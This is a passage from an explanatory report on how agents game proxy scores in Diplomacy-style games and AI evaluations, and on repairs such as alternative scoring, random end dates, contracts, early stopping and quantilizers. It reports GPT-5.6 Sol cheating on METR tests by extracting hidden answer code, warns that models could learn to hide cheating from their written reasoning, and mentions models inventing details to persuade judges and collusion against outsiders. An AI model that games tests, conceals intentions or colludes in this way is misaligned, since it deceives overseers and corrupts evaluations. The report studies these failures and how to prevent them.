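normalised drop height = f(1) − f(λ*).

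If the true reward peaks at 0.80 and ends at 0.55, the drop is 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25. A value of zero means that more pressure never did any net harm. (Their text describes a drop as a value above zero, but the formula makes it negative.)

Karwowski and colleagues tested four kinds of simulated environment: grids, grids with a cliff along one edge, networks of states with random transitions, and branching trees. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second, randomly chosen one. The true reward dropped in 19.3 percent of 30,400 data points. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often a score designed by people would fail. All the environments had only one agent.

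Their explanation is that a learner first improves the proxy in ways that also help the true goal, until it reaches some limit and has to trade one against the other. In a simplified example, an agent can use up to 90 actions to keep agreements or capture centres. The designer values an agreement at 2 and a capture at 1, but the score reverses these values. The agent raises its score by the steepest route, adding two captures for every agreement.

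| Stage | Agreements | Captures | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the actions used | 15 | 30 | 75 | 60 |
| All the actions used | 30 | 60 | 150 | 120 |
| Some agreements replaced | 15 | 75 | 165 | 105 |
| Highest possible score | 0 | 90 | 180 | 90 |

The score and the true value rise together until the agent runs out of actions. After that, the agent can raise the score only by replacing agreements with captures, which lowers the true value. The best possible true value is 180, so the normalised drop height is 90/180 − 120/180, or about −0.17.

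In a real game, nobody knows f exactly, so the designer has to use the observations from the first step instead. The warning sign is a score that keeps rising while those observations level off or fall. A drop of zero shows only that nothing went wrong up to the highest pressure tested, and a designer who had stopped at the third row would have found no drop. Noise tends to make the drop look larger than it is, because the highest of many noisy measurements is probably too high. Running new games at the apparent peak would correct for this.

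In a game with several players, the designer should first train one agent among fixed partners and then train all the agents together. The second step is useful because two neighbours may learn to trade a centre back and forth for reward only when both are learning.

### Correlation before optimisation

Designers often defend a new score by showing that it correlates with an established benchmark, as Duffy and colleagues did with Chatbot Arena, which doesn't test whether a model keeps its promises to six rivals. Such a correlation shows that the score isn't pure noise. But two tests can correlate without measuring the same ability, because strong models tend to do better than weak ones at most things.

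The more serious problem is that the correlation comes from models that were not trained on the score. In the example above, a researcher who saw only agents from the first three rows would find a perfect correlation between the score and the true value, yet further training would lower the true value by a quarter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found in their simulation of recommendation algorithms that even a high correlation over a wide range of strategies does not guarantee that training on the score will raise the true value. It would be more useful to train a few agents on the new score and see whether they also improve on the other benchmark.

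### Held-out results for evolved teams

Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) apply some of these precautions to teams of language-model agents in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*. The paper describes a method that "evolves" a team by repeatedly rewriting its members' prompts and keeping versions that do no worse on a set of validation tasks. They treat this fitness score as an "adversarially-pressured proxy", meaning that the search may raise it without making the team more capable, so they report results on tasks not used in the search.

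Dylan and colleagues compared an evolved team with a single evolved agent, allowing both searches the same number of calls to the model. Each team had a planner, an executor that chose the actions, and a critic, all using the same 7-billion-parameter model. On 134 simulated household tasks, an unevolved agent succeeded 65.7 percent of the time, the single evolved agent 75.4 percent and the team 76.9 percent. A designer who looked only at the highest average would have chosen the team, but it completed just two more tasks than the single evolved agent (p = 0.80) and used 1.8 times as many calls per task. On 80 online-shopping tasks, evolution made almost no difference to the single agent (0.245 against 0.242), and the team did somewhat worse (0.185), although that difference could be chance.

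They also recorded how often each helper changed the executor's action. The planner did so 14 percent of the times it spoke, and the critic did so 41 percent of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that neither helper changed the executor's decisions. The claim that all the benefit came from the executor is also too strong, because evolving only the critic's prompt produced the same 75.4 percent as evolving the single agent. The main comparison doesn't depend on either claim.

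Testing agents on new tasks can reveal that a search has overfitted them to the old ones, but it can't reveal that the score is wrong, because both sets of tasks use the same score. If a shopping score gave credit for buying the wrong item, agents could exploit that flaw just as well on new tasks.

### Read the games

The last step is to read the logs of what the agents did and said, first in the highest-scoring games and then in a random sample of the rest. A designer should worry about any high score that a reader cannot explain from the log. When there are thousands of games, a tool such as the feature search that Yan and colleagues used can point readers to unusual passages.

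Reading also helps to explain failures. The reasoning behind the cat-and-dog games shows that Gemini 3 Pro recognised its convention as arbitrary but used it to avoid giving up 5 for certainty. In the Concordia Contest, Smith and colleagues used a language model to compare what each agent's code was meant to do with what the agent did. They found agents that lost track of their task or acted more selfishly than their designers had intended. A person should check some of these judgements, since the model can also make mistakes.

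Logs can also become a target. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated openly in its tests. METR found this partly reassuring, because such visible cheating suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. It warns that if later models appear to cheat much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. It therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, since that training could teach the model to hide its intentions. Similarly, a Diplomacy developer who penalises agents for writing about betrayal may get agents that betray without writing about it.

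### Reporting runs that an agent gamed

Once a designer finds gamed runs, how they count those runs can decide the result. Suppose an agent plays 20 games, wins 8 legitimately, wins 6 by exploiting a bug, and loses 6. The designer gets a win rate of 40 percent by counting the exploited games as losses, 57 percent by discarding them, and 70 percent by counting them as wins.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a more extreme case. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

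| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard the run | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which measures how often the model succeeded within the rules. That score may understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success instead measures how often the model could get its work accepted, whether or not it cheated.

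Discarding the runs with cheating is neutral only if the model cheats about equally often on every kind of task. Here it left no data for several informative long tasks, which were already scarce. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It also notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate partly reflects how the test was designed.

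A designer should therefore choose the main treatment before seeing the scores, then publish the results under all three, along with the number of gamed runs and how they were defined. In a game with several players, the designer also has to decide how to score the other players. For example, if one player hands centres to a friend in a sum-of-squares game, giving the friend zero would punish the arrangement but wouldn't return the points that the other players lost. Scoring the position before the gift would return them, if the log records when the gift happened.

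## Changing the score, the rules or the pressure on them

Points lost to a gift can be restored by scoring the game from the position before it, but the two friends can try again in the next game. A designer who expects a failure to recur can change the score, change the rules, or limit how hard agents optimise. Potential-based shaping and difference rewards repair a training signal but don't change the underlying score. Players will look for ways around any repair, so it needs the same tests as the original score.

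### Paying leaders differently

Under draw-size scoring, a leader gains whenever somebody eliminates a small player. *Two Tier Scoring* (jay65536, 2019), a thread on the webDiplomacy forum, proposes to remove this gain by making the leader's score depend only on their own centres. Each game is worth 180 points, and a player who leads a draw by more than one centre gets from 60 points for 12 centres to 90 for 17. The other players in the draw split the rest equally.

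In the 12-10-8-4 position, the leader gets 60 points and the others get 40 each. If the third player takes all the smallest player's centres, the leader still gets 60 and so has no reason to help. But the player on 10 centres goes from 40 points to 60, or from 22.2 to 33.3 percent of the total. That gain of 11.1 percentage points is larger than the 8.3 points under draw-size scoring. The repair moves the incentive for draw-whittling from the leader to everyone else. A poster called Restitution explained in the thread that some of this incentive must remain because, when the total is fixed, rewarding small powers for reaching the draw also rewards the other players for keeping them out.

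Another poster, Mercy, offered a simpler version that gives half the points to a leader with at least 14 centres and splits the points equally if no one has that many. In a four-way draw, the fourteenth centre would double the leader's share from 25 to 50 percent, so an ally could greatly raise a leader's score by giving up one centre. jay65536's scale avoids this jump by adding 6 points per centre, but several posters found its full rules hard to follow. jay65536's proposal also still needed play-testing, so the evidence for it comes from arithmetic and experience with other formulas.

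Burgess, in *Proposed DipCon Scoring System*, takes a harsher approach. DipCon is a Diplomacy championship in North America, and Burgess wanted to penalise leaders who settle for large draws. For a draw among n players,

score = 100/n − (own centres − centres of the smallest player in the draw).

Survivors get three points per centre if the others leave them out of the draw or if someone else wins the game. In Burgess's example, England has 17 centres, Russia 10, Turkey 5 and Austria 2. A four-way draw gives England 10 points, Russia 17, Turkey 22 and Austria 25. This gives England good reason to play on and Austria good reason to make itself essential to the defence.

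The formula penalises England for being ahead, whether or not it tried to win. If England lets Austria take three of its centres, the position becomes 14-10-5-5 and England's score rises from 10 to 16. Four players who divide the board 9-9-8-8 and end the game early collect 98 points between them, compared with 82 for 12-10-8-4, so the formula rewards the kind of comfortable draw it was meant to discourage. The points for survivors are a worse flaw because they bring back the "strong second" problem. Russia gets 17 points for holding the four-way draw, but 30 if it keeps its 10 centres while England takes an eighteenth from another player. Burgess calls the proposal a sketch and reports no games played under it.

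Proportional scoring is a milder fix for sum-of-squares. In *Scoring systems*, teccles (2020) suggests scoring each player in a draw by their share of the owned centres and giving a solo winner all the points. A player's score then doesn't change when centres pass between two others, so nobody has a scoring reason to eliminate small powers or to protect them. It also removes the joint gain from gifts between friends. However, players lose a reason to pull back the leader. If the third player takes a centre from the leader in the 12-10-8-4 position, the player on 10 gains about 0.6 percentage points under sum-of-squares and nothing under proportional scoring. teccles accepted this objection, but noted that players often restrain the leader anyway because they want to lead or need to prevent a solo.

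### Caps, minimum levels and hidden formulas

A cap limits how much a player can gain from an extreme result. Townsend's cap at 18 centres, for example, removes the reward for taking more than 18. In Welfare Diplomacy, a designer could try to stop a country from accumulating points behind a stalemate line by capping each player at 5 points a year. France, with ten centres and four units, would then score 5 instead of 6, no more than under a fair division. This would make conquest less rewarding, but it would also let France add a fifth unit without losing points, since ten centres minus five units is still 5.

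A designer could also set minimum levels, for example by ranking agents by welfare but excluding any that keep fewer than 80 percent of their promises. An agent that makes 20 promises could still break four, and would naturally break the four that gain it the most territory. If it added 80 trivial promises, such as not to attack provinces it cannot reach, it could break all 20 of the original ones. A minimum for the poorest player's welfare is harder to meet by padding, because the board limits the total number of points. Requiring at least 3 points for everyone would rule out (12, 5, 4, 1) and (30, 1, 1, 0) but allow (5, 5, 5, 5), although a group could still leave its poorest member on exactly 3.

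Rotating between formulas has little advantage over blending them. If the organiser tosses a coin after the game to choose between draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring, a player who wants the highest average score should play exactly as if each formula counted for half. The organiser could announce that blend instead and avoid adding luck to the results.

Keeping the formula secret stops players from aiming at its details, but it also removes the clear goal that, in Nguyen's account, a game needs. Secrecy also favours anyone who knows the organiser, and players can work out much of the formula from published rankings. A learning agent doesn't need to know the formula, because it can learn from its rewards which behaviour scores well. Hidden measures are therefore more useful for a final evaluation than for training. The nearest evidence with several agents comes from the Concordia Contest,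 where some programs did much worse on hidden scenarios than on public ones, but the organisers hid only the scenarios, not the scoring method.

### An end date nobody knows

Players in Welfare Diplomacy can profit by rearming in year 8 of a ten-year game because the victims have too little time left to benefit from retaliating. Suppose instead that the organiser draws lots after each Winter's scoring, and that the game ends each time with probability p. One player builds two units, which costs 2 points that year. If there is another year, the player takes two undefended centres, disbands the units and gains 2 points. The victims then build units and retake their centres in the following year, if there is one. The aggressor's expected result is

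−2 + 2(1 − p) = −2p.

Each victim pays 1 point to build a unit. Retaking the centre earns a point in every remaining year, and the expected number of remaining years is

(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + … = (1 − p)/p.

This is more than the 1 point it costs only if p is below one half.

| p | Average length (years) | Aggressor's result if victims retake | Aggressor's result if they don't | Victim's return on 1 point |
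|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.2 | +16 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 4 | −0.5 | +4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

When p is above one half, the victims have no reason to retaliate, but the attacker still loses points because the game will probably end before the attack yields a gain. When p is below one half, retaliation is worthwhile and leaves the attacker with no gain. In this example, a random end therefore removes the gain from rearming without relying on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

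The repair depends heavily on victims acting in their own interest. At p = 0.1, the aggressor loses only 0.2 points if both victims respond but gains 16 if neither does, so an attack is worth trying unless the aggressor is about 99 percent sure of retaliation. An aggressor would have had good reason to attack the copies of GPT-4 that Mukobi and colleagues tested. A harsher punishment, such as also taking one of the aggressor's own centres, would deter an aggressor who was less sure of retaliation.

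Random endings also make games vary widely in length. With p = 0.1, one game in ten ends after a single year and about one in eight lasts longer than 20, which is awkward for a tournament and expensive for a research group. A short range of possible end dates is more convenient but can bring the problem back. Suppose the last year is equally likely to be 8, 9 or 10, and a player who rearms in year 7 captures two centres in year 8. On average, the victims would regain exactly as many points as they gave up to retake the centres, so they have no reason to try, and the aggressor gains 2 points on average if they don't. According to jay65536, most North American Diplomacy tournaments end their timed final rounds at a random time within a range, and players near the end of the range face the same problem.

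Simultaneous final matches also withhold information that players could exploit. At the 2012 Olympics, both pairs in the second suspicious badminton match already knew that Yu and Wang had lost the first. If the two matches had started together, they could not have been sure. Yu and Wang would still have had a reason to lose, because they already knew the position of the pair they were avoiding. To remove that reason, the organisers would have had to hold the last matches of every group at once. This requires more courts, and spectators can watch only one match at a time. It also doesn't stop players who agree on their results beforehand, since they don't need to see the other scores.

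### Contracts that players cannot break

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets agents sign contracts that transfer rewards between them. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. The agents may still take any action, but the training environment automatically moves reward from one to another according to what they do. The transfers always sum to zero.

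A suitable contract for Welfare Diplomacy would require anyone who holds a captured centre to give its former owner one point a year. The player who rearms in year 8 would then score 3, 5 and 5, or 13 in total, compared with 15 for staying at peace, so the attacker would lose points by attacking even if nobody else rearmed. Both victims would still get 15.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if a single agent proposes the contract, everyone can observe the whole game, and the possible contracts are varied enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. They tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learning agents in five games. In one, Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, and cleaning it earns no reward. Agents that trained separately neglected the river, but contracts let them transfer reward to one another for each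 piece of waste removed.

Ordinary training worked well in simple games but poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because an agent cannot judge a contract before it has learned how everyone will behave under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained agents under randomly chosen contracts first, then trained them to propose and accept contracts. This produced more total reward than separate training in every case except a harvesting game with only two agents, who had enough space to stay out of each other's way. Each result comes from five runs.

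The total reward doesn't show how the agents divide it. In the proof, the proposer takes the whole gain, leaving the others no better off than without a contract. For example, the two neighbours score 1 each if both stay armed and 3 each if both withdraw, so the proposer can demand a signing fee of 2, finish with 5 and leave the other with 1. Limiting the transfers would make the division fairer but might prevent some useful contracts. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't reliably make the division fair, because they may manipulate the situation in which the next proposal arrives, and the result may no longer be the best for the group.

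The researchers also wrote the possible contract terms by hand, and a badly chosen term is itself a proxy. If agents could add waste to a river as well as remove it, paying them for each piece removed would reward them for polluting. In the Welfare Diplomacy contract, a payment of 1.5 points a year would make it profitable to lose a centre. Only a friend would want to capture the centre on those terms, but friends could use the contract to pass points to each other, which the ordinary rules do not allow.

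The rules of Diplomacy deliberately leave promises unenforced. Adding binding contracts may suit researchers who want agents to reach a good outcome, but researchers who want to know whether agents keep their word could no longer measure it.

### Mediators

A mediator acts for any player who chooses to delegate to it, and everyone knows its plan in advance. For the two neighbours, the mediator could withdraw both armies if both players delegate, and keep the delegating player's army in place if only one does. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 3 and staying armed independently earns 1. If the other stays armed, both choices earn 1. Delegating is therefore never worse than staying armed, so neither player has to trust the other.

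The players must trust the mediator with control over their moves. They may also disagree about its plan, since different plans can favour different players. In a seven-player game, six players could use a mediator to coordinate an attack on the seventh. Contracts can also help their members while harming everyone else.

### What happened when language models tried these rules

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such mechanisms using the same six agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The agents played four *social dilemmas*, games in which each player has a reason to act selfishly although all would do better by cooperating. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points. In the contract and mediator versions, the agents themselves proposed the terms and voted on them.

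In the table, 0 means everybody earned what they would if all acted selfishly, and 100 means they earned as much as under full cooperation. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, in which agents that scored well became more common in the population.

| Mechanism | All match-ups | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None, played once | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition with a random end | 59 | 99 |
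| Reputation, with partners' own past moves | 32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' moves too | 23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

In the repeated games, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, and the same players met every round. In the reputation versions, players changed partners every round, and cooperation fell sharply. More information about earlier partners reduced cooperation further, possibly because the models handled long histories badly. In the games with a mediator, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to it even when the group had chosen a good plan.

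This evidence from games with several agents is encouraging for contracts and mediators but weaker for random end dates. The comparison with a single round changes three things at once: players meet again, remember what happened, and don't know when the game will end. In a separate test on the prisoner's dilemma, varying the chance of continuing between 70 and 90 percent made little difference. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the random end by comparing randomly ended games with repeated games that have the same average length and a known last round.

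The selection results are also limited, because the simulation changes how common the six agents are but doesn't train any of them to find loopholes in a contract. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents for future work. They prove that cooperation is possible in equilibrium under these mechanisms, though universal selfishness remains an equilibrium. They also warn that the same mechanisms could support collusion against outsiders.

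The average score under contracts was 80, but models differed widely. In the mixed population, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude averaged 56 and GPT-4o 45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

### Stopping before the best score

Instead of changing the game, a developer can stop training early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop, based on how much the agent's score rises for each unit of change in its behaviour. Imagine the true reward and the proxy as two arrows that point towards the behaviour each one favours. The developer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between them, and stops when

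gain in score / change in behaviour < sin(θ) × length of the proxy arrow.

In the earlier example with agreements and captures, the arrow for the true value is (2, 1) and the arrow for the score is (1, 2), with agreements listed first. The angle between them is about 37 degrees and each has a length of √5, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. While the agent has unused actions, its score rises by 2.24 per unit of change. Once it has to replace agreements with captures, the gain drops to 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops training. The true value is then 120, and further training would have reduced it to 90.

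If the designer had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.58, and training would have continued all the way to 90. But if the score had been correct, stopping early would have yielded 150 instead of the possible 180.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward, but using it meant losing between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. All of this evidence comes from single agents. Their proof also assumes a fixed environment, but in a multi-agent game the other players may be learning at the same time, so a safe stopping point may not stay safe.

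A *quantilizer*, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, limits the pressure on a score by choosing at random among good options instead of always taking the best. A Diplomacy program could collect plans that human players might choose, rank them by score, and pick randomly from the top 10 percent. No plan would then be more than ten times as likely as it is among human players. If people hand centres to a friend in one game out of 1,000, the program would do so in at most one out of 100.

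Picking from the top 5 percent would raise the expected score but double that limit. The limit also applies to whole plans, but a program that chose each move separately could multiply the likelihood of a bad sequence by ten at every step. The limit follows from arithmetic about one agent's choices and does not cover how other players respond.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour lets an agent improve while staying close to a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a score as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that a base policy encounters. It defines *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy but getting less true reward than the base policy does. For example, average traffic speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey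 times when cars behave like ordinary drivers, but the correlation can break down once an agent optimises speed.

Their penalty measures how often the new policy takes each action in each situation, compared with the base policy:

D = sum of (new frequency − old frequency)² / old frequency.

Dividing by the old frequency makes the penalty larger for actions that used to be rare. Raising an action from 50 to 60 percent of the total adds 0.02 to D, but raising one from 1 to 11 percent adds 1. Developers of language models commonly penalise only changes in the choice of action, which can miss the consequences of those changes. In Diplomacy, a single unusual order may leave a border open and change the rest of the game. Laidlaw and colleagues found that also penalising changes in the situations reached gave better results on the true objective in traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose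 control and language-model training.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that this method offers only a weak guarantee in the worst case. They train the agent against the least favourable true reward that still has a correlation of r with the proxy. Let m be the agent's average proxy score, scaled so that the base policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation is right and the agent stays within situations and actions the base policy covers, its true improvement, in standard deviations, is at least

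r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(D − m²).

With r = 0.6, an agent that raises its proxy score by 1 and has D = 1.25 is guaranteed an improvement of at least 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. An agent with the same proxy gain but D = 2 could do 0.2 worse than the base policy, because more of its behaviour has changed in ways the proxy does not reward.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five environments. This is partly expected because they trained for the worst case, but their agents also had higher and steadier average results across many levels of correlation. In both sets of experiments, agents faced a faulty reward but no rival agents trying to exploit them. The method also discourages any strategy the base policy never tries, including good ones.

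Some older evidence comes from Diplomacy, a game with several players. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained agents called Diplodocus to maximise reward while staying close to a model of human play. Self-play alone had not been enough for a game that requires cooperation with people. In a 200-game tournament without messages, with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating.

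Staying near human play therefore need not make an agent weak. But the tournament judged agents by their game results, so it did not test whether staying near human play stops them from exploiting a faulty score. An agent that imitates tournament players may also learn their habits, including grabbing centres in the last year.

### Restraint is no defence against other players

Manheim points out that limiting an agent's optimisation can stop it from exploiting others or over-optimising by accident, but does not protect it from agents that exploit it. Early stopping would not have helped England and France in Welfare Diplomacy, which were already restrained enough to disarm and keep peaceful intentions while Germany took their home centres.

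The results without a mechanism in *CoopEval* support the objection that a developer who restrains one agent may lose to competitors who don't restrain theirs. GPT-4o was the only agent that still cooperated about half the time in most of the single-round games, and it scored below what everyone would have earned by acting selfishly. Selection then drove it out of the population.

A restrained agent therefore also needs either the ability to recognise and respond to exploitation or rules that make exploitation unprofitable. Manheim adds that agents can exploit coordination mechanisms too, though game theory research has found ways to prevent this in some cases.

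### Human judges

A human judge who reads the messages and knows what happened in earlier games can sometimes tell a gift to a friend from a concession won by skilful negotiation. Judges can also apply the intended goal to a trick that nobody foresaw, whereas designers would have to revise a formula to cover it. This is the best argument for giving judges the final say over suspicious results.

Judging takes time, however, and Manheim notes that human oversight is already infeasible in many automated systems. Judges disagree and make mistakes. They may also favour players who explain themselves well, and once their approval affects the result, it becomes another proxy. El and Zou's models learned to win over an audience, sometimes by inventing details. Organisers also have their own interests, since a scandal may embarrass them more than quiet manipulation would.

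An organiser who cannot review every game can still deter some cheating. The gift of three centres under sum-of-squares scoring raised the friends' combined share by about 8.5 percentage points. Suppose judges detect a fraction d of such gifts, reverse them and impose a fine F. The arrangement stops paying when

d × F > (1 − d) × 8.5.

The fine must exceed 34 points if the organiser detects one gift in five, and about 77 points if the organiser detects one in ten. A 77-point fine would be a harsh punishment for a wrongly accused player. The organiser can lower the necessary fine by reviewing more games, starting with those in which a player left several centres undefended near the end.

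The table matches the main failures to a possible repair.

| Failure | Sign | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader helps eliminate small players to shrink the draw | Long endings in which nobody approaches 18 centres | Fix the leader's score by centre count | Other players gain more from eliminations |
| Friends pass centres to each other | Undefended centres in the last year | Proportional scoring, with judges for suspicious games | Less reason to restrain the leader; time and mistaken accusations |
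| One country farms welfare points behind a defensive line | High welfare for one armed player among disarmed neighbours | Cap yearly points | Extra soldiers become free above the cap |
| Players betray one another before a known end | Rearmament clusters in the last years | Random end date | Uneven game lengths; victims must be willing to retaliate |
| Selfish play leaves everybody worse off | A stand-off that all players would prefer to leave | Contracts or a mediator | Enforcement, unequal gains and possible collusion |
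| Players use earlier results to choose when to lose | Listless play in later matches | Simultaneous final matches | More venues; no protection against prior agreements |
| A learner's score rises while the intended goal suffers | Independent observations level off or fall | Early stopping, a quantilizer or a penalty for straying | Lost performance; mostly single-agent evidence |
| Agents trained by self-play cooperate badly with people | Good self-play results but poor results with human partners | Training tied to human play | Agents may copy human faults |
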